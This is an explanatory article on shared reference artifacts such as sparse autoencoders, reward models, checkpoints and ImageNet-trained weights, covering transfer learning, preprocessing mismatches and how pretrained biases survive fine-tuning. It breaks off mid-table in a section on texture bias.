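# Shared reference resources in vision, genomics and physics as precedents for releasing AI research artifacts

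## What is a shared reference artifact, and which ones does AI research release?

A shared reference artifact is a dataset, fitted model or standard that many research groups use instead of making their own. The best known is probably the human reference genome, the agreed DNA sequence that laboratories compare other people's DNA with. Computer vision researchers have long reused networks that others trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and particle physicists reuse one another's collision data and fitted tables. AI laboratories now publish sparse autoencoders, reward models and model checkpoints as comparable resources for research on language models.

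Suppose a researcher wants to find out what happens inside Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that anyone can download from Google. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks the model's internal signals down into a few components at a time. To train one, the researcher would have to run a lot of text through Gemma, collect the signals and fit the SAE to them. Instead, the researcher can load a finished SAE with a few lines of Python from the page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, filling in one name for the release and another for the layer, size and sparsity.

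People who use the file inherit its makers' decisions about which layers to cover, how large a dictionary to learn and which text to train on. Google generally recommends a dictionary of about 64,000 or 256,000 entries with 30 to 60 of them active at a time, and a newcomer has little reason to pick anything else. Users also inherit mistakes. The sample code specifies layer 12, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the technical paper for the whole suite, lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for that set. Layer 12 is on the list for the smallest Gemma 3 model, so somebody probably copied the line from another page. That mistake is easy to catch, but an oddity in the training text would be much harder for a user to notice.

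### The basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called *weights* (or parameters). Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples. People share files of weights so that others can run the network without repeating the training. Some share them through a *model zoo*, a public collection of trained weights in a common format. *Fine-tuning* is further training of existing weights on a new task or dataset. A *checkpoint* is a model's weights at one point in training, which may be the end.

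Training also involves chance. The weights usually start from random values, and the examples arrive in a shuffled order. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices. If a team reruns the same recipe and changes only the seed, the new run ends with different weights.

When a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. Single numbers in the list are often hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. McDougall and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because it distinguishes what the SAE has learned from the concepts the language model itself may use, since the two need not match. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page compares an SAE to a biologist's microscope. The comparison is roughly right, but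 unlike a microscope's lens, an SAE's dictionary depends on the text its makers used.

After training, a latent has a number but no label. To label it, researchers look at the examples on which it is most active and describe what they have in common, as Google PAIR explains in a beginners' guide, or they have a stronger language model write the description. The Qwen Team at Alibaba gives an example in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the paper for its own SAE release. One of the team's models was given an English prompt and switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on that answer and found number 6159, which tracks Chinese text, near the top. Suppressing this latent removed the Chinese and kept the English answer.

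A *reward model* takes an answer and returns a score, which should predict how much people would like the answer. Its makers typically train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Other developers use the scores to train or rank their own models.

### How large the releases are

The SAE in the example belongs to Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. The models come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base version and a chat version. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement reports about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters, a scale few university groups could match. Google DeepMind said that, to its knowledge, this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory as of December 2025.

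No larger suite of SAEs seems to have appeared since. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers all layers of seven models. The layer counts and dictionary sizes listed by the Qwen Team imply 544 SAEs with roughly 250 billion parameters in total, about a quarter of Google DeepMind's figure. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has studied a far larger language model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, but its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* comes with only two SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse and test latents, is a reasonable place to look for newer suites, but no larger one appears in the headlines of its blog, *The Residual Stream*, up to 9 November 2026.

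The newest of those headlines concerns 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Neurons are part of the language model itself, so researchers can study them without training a dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe in a few words. It is still early to say whether they are right, but if they are, researchers may need borrowed dictionaries less than they thought. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi judged an earlier companion essay from the same company to be solid but "in some ways overstated".

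Releases of checkpoints are growing as well. On 30 November 2026, the non-profit institute Ai2 published Olmicro, five small language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five share an architecture and a training recipe. Ai2 also released checkpoints from throughout training, along with the code and logs.

### Three ways to use an artifact

A shared artifact can be a *starting point* to build from, a *measuring standard* or an *object of study*. Several of the artifacts here are more than one of these.

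| Artifact | Main use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained weights | Starting point: a group fine-tunes them on its own pictures | Measuring standard: a common score for image generators compares pictures by the activations of an ImageNet-trained network |
| Human reference genome | Measuring standard: laboratories report where a person's DNA differs from it | |
| Public collision data | Object of study: physicists search old recordings for new effects | |
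| Standard fits and maps in physics | Measuring standard: experimenters put the fitted values into their own predictions | |
| SAEs | Measuring standard: researchers describe a model's activations in terms of latents | Object of study: researchers ask whether the latents match anything the model uses |
| Reward models | Measuring standard: developers score and rank answers | Starting point: developers train new models on the scores |
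| Checkpoints | Object of study: researchers trace when an ability appears | Starting point: researchers continue training from a chosen moment |

Ai2 lists both uses in the last row as purposes of Olmicro. The reward-model row is less clear-cut. A developer who trains on the scores doesn't work directly with the reward model's weights, but the new model still picks up the reward model's preferences. For tracking defects, that is close enough to building from the reward model.

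The same defect does different damage depending on how a group uses the artifact. Suppose its makers left some kind of example out of the training data. A group that fine-tunes the weights on its own data may repair the gap without knowing about it. A group that uses the artifact to take measurements can't repair the gap this way, so it affects every measurement. For a group that studies the artifact itself, the gap is one of the artifact's properties, and it causes errors only if the group generalises to models it hasn't examined.

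### Three questions to put to each artifact

Shared artifacts caused more problems in some of the older fields than in others, and the answers to three questions explain much of the difference. These questions are only a way to compare the cases, not an established test in the literature.

- Is there a fact against which somebody could correct the artifact?
- How cheaply can a user make a second one?
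- Do other resources depend on its identifiers?

The reference genome can be checked against human DNA, since a laboratory that suspects an error can sequence that stretch again. A new measurement can likewise contradict a physics fit. SAEs are harder to check. One can measure how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, but a good reconstruction does not establish that the latents are the concepts the model uses, and McDougall and colleagues say the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. A reward model would have to be checked against people's preferences, and people disagree. A checkpoint is a record of what one training run produced, so its publisher can mislabel it, but little else about it can be wrong.

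Reference artifacts range from trivial to impossible to duplicate. Nobody can build another Large Hadron Collider to check a dataset. Most groups could not produce a second full suite on the scale of Gemma Scope 2, but a single SAE is within their reach. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open model, though with infrastructure built for the purpose. Some groups use existing artifacts and also train their own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists its transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate one step of a model's computation, in an appendix. They include four sets from other teams, among them Gemma Scope 2's, as well as new ones trained and released by the paper's own team.

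Identifiers are the names and numbers that other people's work uses to refer to parts of a reference artifact. Geneticists give the location of a variant as a position on a chromosome of the reference genome, so a new version with shifted positions affects every database that stores them. SAE users do something similar on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* labels its examples in the form "Layer 53, feature 50705". The title of Neuronpedia's page *26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k* gives the layer, the suite, the type of tool and the dictionary size, and a user adds a latent's number to reach it. (Google's own page gives the same size, 262,144, as 256k.) A latent's number applies only to one particular file. If the makers retrained the SAE from a new seed to fix a fault, the number 50705 would belong to a different latent, and old references to it would be wrong.

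Dependence on a shared artifact need not be permanent. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, used the 2024 version of Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind said the course would switch to the new suite, though a set of exercises is much easier to rewrite than years of hospital records.

### Rerunning and replicating

Researchers often propose releasing artifacts as a remedy for work that nobody else can reproduce. It works well when a paper leaves out details of the training run, such as a data filter or the random seed, which is common. A second team repeating the run has to guess the missing details, so it ends up with a somewhat different artifact and a somewhat different result. It then cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or its own guess was. If the first team publishes the trained artifact, the second team can test the finding on it without guessing.

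*REINS-SAE*, a release of this kind, contains the exact SAEs behind a paper at EMNLP 2026, a language-technology conference, on using latents to make a model refuse requests. A separate code repository supplies the method and the evaluation protocol. Neither the SAE files nor their bundle includes the training text, so a reader can repeat the paper's analysis but cannot retrain the SAEs from the release alone. Outsiders can only use the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs as released, because the Qwen Team trained them on in-house data.

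At that point the reader has *rerun* the analysis, with the same artifact and the same steps. A rerun can expose a bug in the analysis code or a miscopied number, but it does not test the artifact. If ten groups download the same SAE and suppress latent 6159, all ten will probably see the Chinese text vanish, and their agreement is almost no evidence that a second SAE for the same model would contain a similar latent. If the dictionary lumps two concepts together, all ten groups will find them lumped together. To *replicate* the finding, a group has to make or obtain a new artifact and check whether the result recurs.

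A replication proves more when more of it is new. A new seed tests whether the first run was a fluke. New training text tests more, and a new team with its own recipe tests more still. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model in this way reported different results. This is a blogger's summary of the field in 2024 and 2025, not a measurement, but it gives some reason to worry that dictionaries depend heavily on their makers' choices.

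Two artifacts with different names can also be less independent than they look. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for Gemma's chat models by fine-tuning the ones for the base models. This makes the two sets easy to compare, but a latent that appears in both has not been found independently twice. The suite includes extra seeds for some sets, but only for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity in each. Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a small model, may allow a better test because both *REINS-SAE* and *Qwen-Scope* provide SAEs for it. If the two teams trained theirs separately, anyone with a finding from one set only needs to download the other to test it there.

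When an artifact is itself the object of study, a rerun establishes more. Running a particular checkpoint again settles whether it can add three-digit numbers. But one training run is a single sample, however many people download it, so it can't settle whether models in general learn addition at a certain stage of training.

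## How did ImageNet-trained weights become the default in computer vision?

ImageNet-trained weights became the default in computer vision as they became easier to use. In 2012, a group that wanted such weights had to train a large network itself. By the end of 2014, it could download a trained network with a short script and adapt it to a few thousand images of its own. Researchers didn't carefully test how much the weights helped until 2018 and 2019.

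ImageNet's yearly recognition contest used about 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest with AlexNet, an eight-layer network. The first five layers detect small patterns anywhere in a picture, and the last three combine those patterns into a score for each category. *DeCAF* (2013), by Donahue, Jia and colleagues, reports that a single AlexNet misclassified 40.7% of the validation pictures and that the winning entry cut this to 36.7% by averaging seven networks.

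Most vision groups couldn't easily do the same. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, describe a researcher who leaves the coffee room curious about deep learning but without the time, programming skills or labelled data to try it. The lack of data was probably the biggest problem, because a network of AlexNet's size trained on a few thousand pictures tends to memorise them and fail on new ones.

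### Features that worked on other tasks

Donahue and colleagues got round this by training their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, freezing its weights and running pictures from other collections through it. They ignored the scores for the 1,000 categories and kept the activations of a late hidden layer as a description of each picture. They then trained a linear classifier on these descriptions. Such a classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can be trained on few examples.

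With 30 training pictures per category, the borrowed features reached 86.9% on Caltech-101, an older collection of object photographs. The best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed descriptions, had reached 84.3%. The borrowed features also beat the best earlier results on bird species (58.8% against 56.8%) and on 397 kinds of scene (40.9% against 38.0%). One set of weights therefore beat methods that were each built for their task, although the margins were modest and the older methods had not learned from a million extra pictures. When the team gave the same network random weights, its descriptions were only about as good as hand-designed ones, so the ImageNet training mattered.

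Donahue and colleagues released their weights so that others could extract the same features without retraining. Their copy of Krizhevsky's network had an error of 42.9%, slightly worse than the original. They had squashed pictures into a square, whereas Krizhevsky's team cropped them, and had left out a step that varies the colour and lighting of the training pictures. They thought this omission explained much of the gap.

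Razavian and colleagues repeated the exercise with OverFeat, another public ImageNet network, on tasks chosen to be progressively less like ImageNet's. A linear classifier using 4,096 of the network's activations for each picture scored 77.2 on the object pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, against 71.1 for the best earlier method in their comparison. On indoor scenes it scored 69.0%, against 64.0% for a system whose part detectors took weeks to select and train. On flowers it scored 86.8%, against 80.7% for an earlier method. These results include some simple additions, such as cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. The features did less well at finding pictures of the same sculpture.

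Razavian and colleagues concluded that researchers must compare any new recognition algorithm with generic features and a simple classifier, which made the weights a baseline as well as a starting point.

### The Caffe Model Zoo

A researcher still needed software to run the borrowed network, and Caffe, from the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC), provided it. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) complained in *Caffe* that replicating a published network could take months. Of the six software packages they compared, Caffe was the only one still under development that came with both training code and ready-made weights.

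In September 2014 BVLC added a model zoo with a standard way of packaging a network. BVLC's *Caffe Model Zoo* (2014) lists the contents of a package:

| Item | Required? | What it gives the user |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture file | Yes | The layers and how they connect |
| Solver file | Yes | Training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) |
| Caffe release or code commit | Yes | The exact version of the software behind the training run |
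| Notes on training data and modelling choices | Yes | Free text |
| Licence | Yes | Terms of use |
| Web address and checksum of the weights | No | Where the file is, and a fingerprint to check the download against |

One script fetched the description, and another fetched the weights and verified the checksum. Contributors chose where to host their weights, and BVLC mentioned Dropbox as an option. The checksum was optional, and without it a user had no easy way to notice that somebody had replaced the file.

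The format also had no required fields for the random seed, the list of training images or known failures, none of which a checksum would record. Contributors could put this information in the notes, but they didn't have to.

BVLC's own reference network, CaffeNet, is a good example of what users received. According to BVLC's readme, Jeff Donahue trained it as a replication of AlexNet, except that he swapped the order of pooling and normalisation and again left out the lighting variation. The released file is a snapshot of the run at step 310,000, and it scores 57.4% on the validation pictures. The best snapshot, at step 313,000, scored 57.412%, so the choice made practically no difference to accuracy. But everybody who built on CaffeNet was using the same snapshot from a single run.

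BVLC also offered a closer copy under the name AlexNet, which likewise omitted the lighting variation. In September 2014, BVLC (2014) listed this file under a non-commercial licence. The Berkeley group, later called BAIR, lists a file with the same checksum, and therefore the same weights, as "unrestricted". The legal position still rests on the group's own interpretation. On its model page, BAIR concedes that some ImageNet photographs may be under copyright, but argues that the weights are free to share because they contain none of the pictures.

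Downloading trained weights saved days of computation. BAIR's tutorial gives 26.5 seconds for every 20 training steps on a K40, a graphics processor of the time, so 310,000 steps would take about four days and eighteen hours, not counting failed attempts. A laboratory with the right hardware and skills could manage this, but many had neither. Other teams soon added their own networks to the public list on Caffe's *Model Zoo*, including Places-CNN and the VGG networks from the 2014 contest.

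### How transfer works

Researchers call the reuse of weights on a new task *transfer*. Suppose a botanist wants to sort photographs into 102 kinds of flower. One of the contributed models, *CaffeNet fine-tuned for Oxford flowers dataset*, does this in three steps:

1. Load the CaffeNet weights and resize the photographs to the size the network expects.
2. Replace the last layer. The old one has 1,000 outputs, one per ImageNet category. The new one has 102 and starts from random weights.
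3. Train on the flower pictures, with a low learning rate for the old layers and a higher one for the new layer.

The different learning rates in the last step preserve what the old layers already do well while letting the new layer learn from scratch. After 50,000 training steps, the network classified 93% of its test pictures correctly. Razavian and colleagues had reported 86.8% accuracy, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because this test used 1,020 pictures and the usual test set has 6,149.

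The botanist could instead freeze the old layers and train only the new one, which is roughly what Donahue and colleagues did. The frozen layers then have to process each picture only once, because their output for it never changes. The researchers' software handled about 40 pictures a second on an eight-core machine without a graphics processor, so 2,000 flower pictures would take under a minute.

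Fine-tuning takes more computation than using a frozen network, and it usually works better. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared the two methods on 192 combinations of network and dataset, and fine-tuning did better in 179. With only 47 to 800 pictures in total, though, the frozen network did as well or better.

Some researchers freeze only the early layers. These layers mostly respond to edges and textures, which appear in almost any photograph, while later layers are more specific to the original categories. Kornblith and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yosinski and colleagues in which AlexNet was transferred between pictures of natural and man-made things. Freezing the first layer did not reduce accuracy, but freezing later layers reduced it a lot.

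### How much the weights helped

By 2018 most vision researchers assumed that they should start from ImageNet weights and that a network with a higher ImageNet score was a better starting point. Kornblith and colleagues tested both assumptions with 16 networks on 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images. They tried each network with its ImageNet weights frozen, with those weights fine-tuned, and trained from random weights.

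The ImageNet score predicted the score on the new tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen networks and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones, but only after the team had retrained all the networks with the same settings. With the weights that other groups had published, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. Some of those groups had used training settings, such as dropout and label smoothing, that changed the ImageNet score by less than one percentage point but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. The loss was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning mostly removed it, but users could not detect it from the published ImageNet scores when choosing which weights to download.

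Starting from ImageNet weights beat starting from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations, though sometimes by very little. On a dataset of car models, the best network reached 93.3% accuracy with ImageNet weights and 92.7% without them. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more car pictures than the car dataset, but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, and the task was to tell 196 models apart. Fine-tuning the ImageNet weights was also faster, taking an average of 1,151 steps to get close to its best result, compared with 19,531 for training from scratch.

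He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, suspected that earlier comparisons had stopped training too soon. They worked on object detection, in which a network must draw a box around every object and name it. Their dataset, COCO, had 118,000 training pictures of everyday scenes. They trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from scratch, kept the settings that others had tuned for ImageNet weights, and varied the length of training and the number of pictures. The scores below are average precision, which goes up to 100 and penalises missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

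| COCO training pictures | From ImageNet weights | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000, usual schedule (180,000 steps) | 40.3 | 36.8 |
| 118,000, long schedule (540,000 steps) | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

ImageNet weights look clearly better on the usual training schedule, but the advantage disappears with three times as many steps. Training from scratch also catches up with 35,000 and 10,000 images, although at 10,000 it needed 220,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the network that started from ImageNet weights. Training from scratch breaks down somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. Tuning it separately for the smallest set raised its score only to 5.4.

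How well training from scratch works depends on more than the number of pictures. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 77.6 even with about 15,000 pictures, compared with 82.7 for ImageNet pre-training. VOC pictures have 2.3 labelled objects on average, while COCO's have about seven, and He and colleagues suspect that this makes VOC behave like a smaller dataset.

"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" calls the practice a "historical workaround" for a shortage of data and computing power. I think its results are slightly more favorable to pre-training than that phrase suggests.

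Training from scratch took roughly as much computation as pre-training and fine-tuning together, so without shared weights, every group would have had to do all of that computation itself. For this reason, He and colleagues themselves expected the weights to stay useful.

Medical images are a harder test because they look very different from the everyday photographs in ImageNet. *Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) used about 250,000 photographs of the back of the eye to train networks to recognise diabetic eye disease. It reported the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient who needs a specialist above a random one who doesn't. ResNet-50, a standard network, reached 96.7% from ImageNet weights and 96.4% from scratch. A network with about a twentieth of the parameters reached 95.8% either way. On chest x-rays, ImageNet weights improved results for some conditions and worsened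 them for others, mostly by less than the variation between repeated runs.

The ImageNet weights helped more when there were fewer eye photographs to train on. They raised ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points with 5,000 photographs, 0.4 with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000. Raghu and colleagues attributed the gain at 5,000 largely to ResNet-50's size, since smaller networks gained 0.3 points or less. That seems right, but ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights still scored higher at 5,000 than any other network they tried (94.6%, against 93.9% for the runner-up), so a clinic with that many labelled photographs would have had some reason to download it.

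The same team also tested whether the network was reusing what it had learned from photographs. They drew new random weights for each layer with the same average and spread as the ImageNet weights, which destroys every learned pattern but keeps the scale of the weights. With 10,000 pictures, this scored 94.4%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary random weights and 94.8% for the ImageNet weights. Nearly three quarters of the benefit therefore came from the scale of the weights. Most of the reuse of learned patterns was in the lowest layers, where simple synthetic stripe filters worked as well as the ImageNet ones.

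Together, the three studies support using ImageNet weights by default for groups with a few thousand labelled examples or little computing time. For groups with tens of thousands of examples, the weights mainly shortened training. None of the studies addressed the biases that the weights carried over from ImageNet, which are easy to miss in accuracy scores.

### What researchers start from now

Kaiming He and colleagues suggested collecting more data for the task itself. Developers of general-purpose vision models instead kept scaling up pre-training, and many stopped using labels. In *self-supervised* training, a network learns from the pictures alone, for example by producing matching descriptions for two crops of the same photograph. *DINOv3* (2025), from Meta, reports state-of-the-art results on a wide range of tasks with the image network frozen. In that respect, practice has returned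 to the approach Donahue and colleagues used, a fixed network with a small trained part on top.

An example of the change comes from robotics, where *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) compares labelled-ImageNet weights with DINOv3 weights in the vision network of a robot controller. It tests each network trained from scratch, frozen and fine-tuned. The runs from scratch are worth including because work in 2018 showed that training from random weights can compete with pretraining. However, the ImageNet weights are in a ResNet-18 and the DINOv3 weights are in a small vision transformer, so a difference in results could come from the architecture rather than the training data.

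The paper treats the ImageNet network as the conventional choice, so the old weights were still used as a baseline in September 2025. Neither paper counts which weights vision groups load, so it is hard to say how complete the switch is.

The newer weights are also much harder to remake. DINOv3's training set has 1.7 billion images, over a thousand times as many as the ImageNet contest set. A laboratory that distrusted CaffeNet could train its own copy in under a week on one graphics processor, but few users of DINOv3 could retrain it. Comparing the large DINOv3 model with a smaller one is not much of a check either, because Meta trained the smaller models to imitate the large one (*distillation*).

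## What unnoticed assumptions did ImageNet-trained weights carry?

ImageNet-trained weights work properly only on images prepared the same way as the training images. They also carry associations from ImageNet, such as between wire mesh and fences, some of which survive fine-tuning. Researchers used one set of weights to score image generators, so its quirks affected the scores. Software libraries also published several sets of weights under one name. Most users chose weights by their ImageNet accuracy, which is a poor indicator of these problems.

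### Preparing the picture

A picture file stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Training tends to go better when a network's inputs are centred on zero, so developers subtract an average colour first, but their methods differ. OpenVINO's *caffenet*, a reference page for the Berkeley group's CaffeNet, lists the colours in the order blue, green, red and gives the values to subtract as 104, 117 and 123. Torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch, puts red first. Its usual recipe scales the numbers to between 0 and 1, subtracts the ImageNet average for each colour and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

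An orange-brown pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 goes through the two recipes like this:

| Step | Caffe | Torchvision |
|---|---|---|
| Order the colours | 50, 100, 200 | 200, 100, 50 |
| Scale | No change | Divide by 255: 0.784, 0.392, 0.196 |
| Subtract the averages | 104, 117, 123 | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 |
| Divide by the spread | No change | 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 |
| Result | -54, -17, 77 | 1.31, -0.29, -0.93 |

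The program runs without an error message even if the user picks the wrong recipe, because the network receives three numbers either way. If a user subtracts Caffe's averages but forgets to put blue first, the pixel becomes 96, -17, -73. CaffeNet treats the first number as blue, so it processes the orange-brown pixel as bright blue. It will still recognise many objects, because the outlines and patterns are intact.

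*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy depends on colour. With the colour removed from easy ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 8% of its accuracy, and MobileNetV3, a smaller network, lost 14%. Wrong colours may do more harm than missing ones. But a user who saw a loss of that size on a new dataset could easily blame the dataset.

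Mixing up the scales is worse. Torchvision's values are nearly 60 times smaller than Caffe's, so an image scaled for torchvision would be almost blank as input to CaffeNet, and accuracy would probably be little better than chance. A user would notice that unless fine-tuning hid it. When all the layers are trained, they can partly adapt to the wrong scale, and the user sees only a mediocre result.

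Even careful users get slightly different accuracy figures from the same weights. BVLC reported 57.4% for its CaffeNet file, whereas OpenVINO reports 56.7%, perhaps because they resized or cropped the images differently. BVLC's model zoo format had no separate field for colour order or average pixel values. Newer versions of torchvision attach the right preparation steps to each set of weights, so programs can call them without anyone retyping these values.

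### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Users can look up a network's colour order, but finding out which visual cues it has learned to rely on is much harder. CaffeNet may keep bad associations from ImageNet even after a botanist fine-tunes it on well-chosen flower pictures. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for why this can happen.

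For a linear classifier, write the inputs for one picture as x, the weights as w, their weighted sum as w·x and the correct label as y, either 0 or 1. One training step changes the weights as follows:

w_new = w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

Here η is the learning rate and σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Each training step changes w by a multiple of the picture x. If a pattern v is absent from all the new pictures (v·x = 0 for each of them), the classifier's response to that pattern, w·v, stays exactly as it was learned from ImageNet, no matter how many steps are taken.

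Deep networks aren't linear, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-18, a small standard network. They put a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained the network on the altered ImageNet, and transferred it to other datasets without squares. Then they added the square to test pictures the network had classified correctly and counted how often the answer became wrong. With frozen layers, the square caused more errors on every dataset than it did in networks transferred from clean ImageNet. Fine-tuning all the layers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Putting the square on more of the dogs didn't reliably strengthen it.

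They also tried to correct the bias by adding yellow squares evenly across all the classes of the new dataset. This worked when all the layers could change, but not when most were frozen. ResNet-18 may also be an unfavourable case, since the other architectures they tried were more robust to the square after full fine-tuning.

Yellow squares on dogs would not appear in a dataset by accident, so the more important tests used associations that ImageNet already contained. Two of its 1,000 categories are "chainlink fence" and "tennis ball". Laying a wire mesh over ordinary ImageNet pictures shifted the network's predictions towards "chainlink fence", and adding a yellow disc shifted them towards "tennis ball".

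The team then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes, none of which is a fence or a ball. With the mesh or the disc on every test picture, the fine-tuned network's answers concentrated in particular classes, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 still spread its answers almost evenly. The difference appeared whether the team froze layers or fine-tuned the whole network, so even 50,000 new pictures had not removed the old associations. An overlay on every picture is an extreme test, though, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary pictures the network would get wrong.

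Another of their experiments is closer to a mistake someone might actually make. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures where people appeared with every dog but with none of the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 dog pictures and 485 cat pictures, none of which included people. Adding people to a picture still strongly affected the network's answers, even after they had fine-tuned every layer.

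Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, replied that users can correct much of this by choosing their fine-tuning data carefully. They worked mainly with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labels such as "earrings" and "bags under the eyes". To get a strongly biased starting point, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women. They then fine-tuned all its layers on 1,024 portraits for each of 11 other labels. For seven labels, the result was no more biased than if they had started from networks trained on other tasks, such as detecting hats, but for the other four it was more biased.

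With enough new data, the biased starting point stopped mattering. This took around 512 portraits for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to spot and, in these portraits, more closely correlated with gender.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of portraits in a set where only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. A network that had learned from unlabelled ImageNet pictures wrongly reported bags on men 46 percentage points more often than on women. When the team raised women's share of the positive examples to 30%, the gap shrank to 27 points and the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. At 30%, giving the existing portraits different weights in training, without collecting new ones, helped about half as much.

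The same approach helped when the starting network had not been trained on one version of a category, such as brown hair in a task about light hair. With 128 portraits, raising that version's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% made up for the gap in six of 12 such cases. In a similar test on household objects from around the world, ImageNet weights reached 8.4% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for weights from a more geographically varied collection. Raising the share of varied pictures in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 20% increased the ImageNet weights' accuracy to 21.7%. All of these accuracies are low, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

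Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the earlier paper reached a gloomier conclusion because it froze layers. That explains only part of the difference, since the fence, the tennis ball and the people next to dogs also had an effect after full fine-tuning. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An association tends to survive if nothing in the new data contradicts it, and weakens if the new data includes counterexamples and all the layers can change. But somebody has to suspect a bias before they can collect counterexamples. Gender is easy to think of in a collection of portraits, but few people would think of adding chainlink fences to pictures of frogs and lorries.

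Training from scratch does not avoid bias either. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with and without ImageNet pre-training on Waterbirds, a task of telling land birds from water birds. The networks trained from scratch had learned to associate yellow with land birds. A yellow patch raised their average confidence in "landbird" by 12 percentage points, but lowered that of the pre-trained networks by 4 points. A human face in the background raised the pre-trained networks' confidence by up to 4 points and barely affected the others. The pre-trained networks were also more accurate overall, at 89.1% against 63.9%, so they would be the better choice for most purposes despite their sensitivity to faces.

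### Shape, colour and texture

Researchers have also looked for more general preferences, and two well-known results seem to contradict each other. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, reported that ImageNet networks prefer shape. A year later Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that they prefer texture. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50.)

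Ritter and colleagues borrowed their test from research on how children learn words. For example, they showed an Inception network a silver tuning fork and checked whether its activations were more similar to those for a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo. The object with the same shape was the closer match in 97% of such cases, and in 68% of cases on a set of photographs from psychologists. They then trained a second network on top of the first, which they kept frozen, and the second network inherited almost exactly the same preference for shape.

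Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, their answer matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was only 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

The two tests gave the networks different choices. In the first, shape competed with colour, and texture was not an option. A black tuning fork has the same outline as a silver one, but it also has the same parallel prongs and narrow stem, so a network could match the forks by these small details without using the overall outline. The 2017 result therefore shows that colour was the weaker cue, but it provides little evidence about whether networks use outlines as people do.

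Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the texture preference to the common practice of training on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop from a picture of a cat might show only fur, but its label is still "cat", so training rewards the network for recognizing fur. The table gives ResNet-50's results when the team changed the crops and distorted the training pictures. The middle column is the share of shape answers on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, leaving out answers that matched neither cue.

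| Training pictures | Shape answers | ImageNet accuracy |
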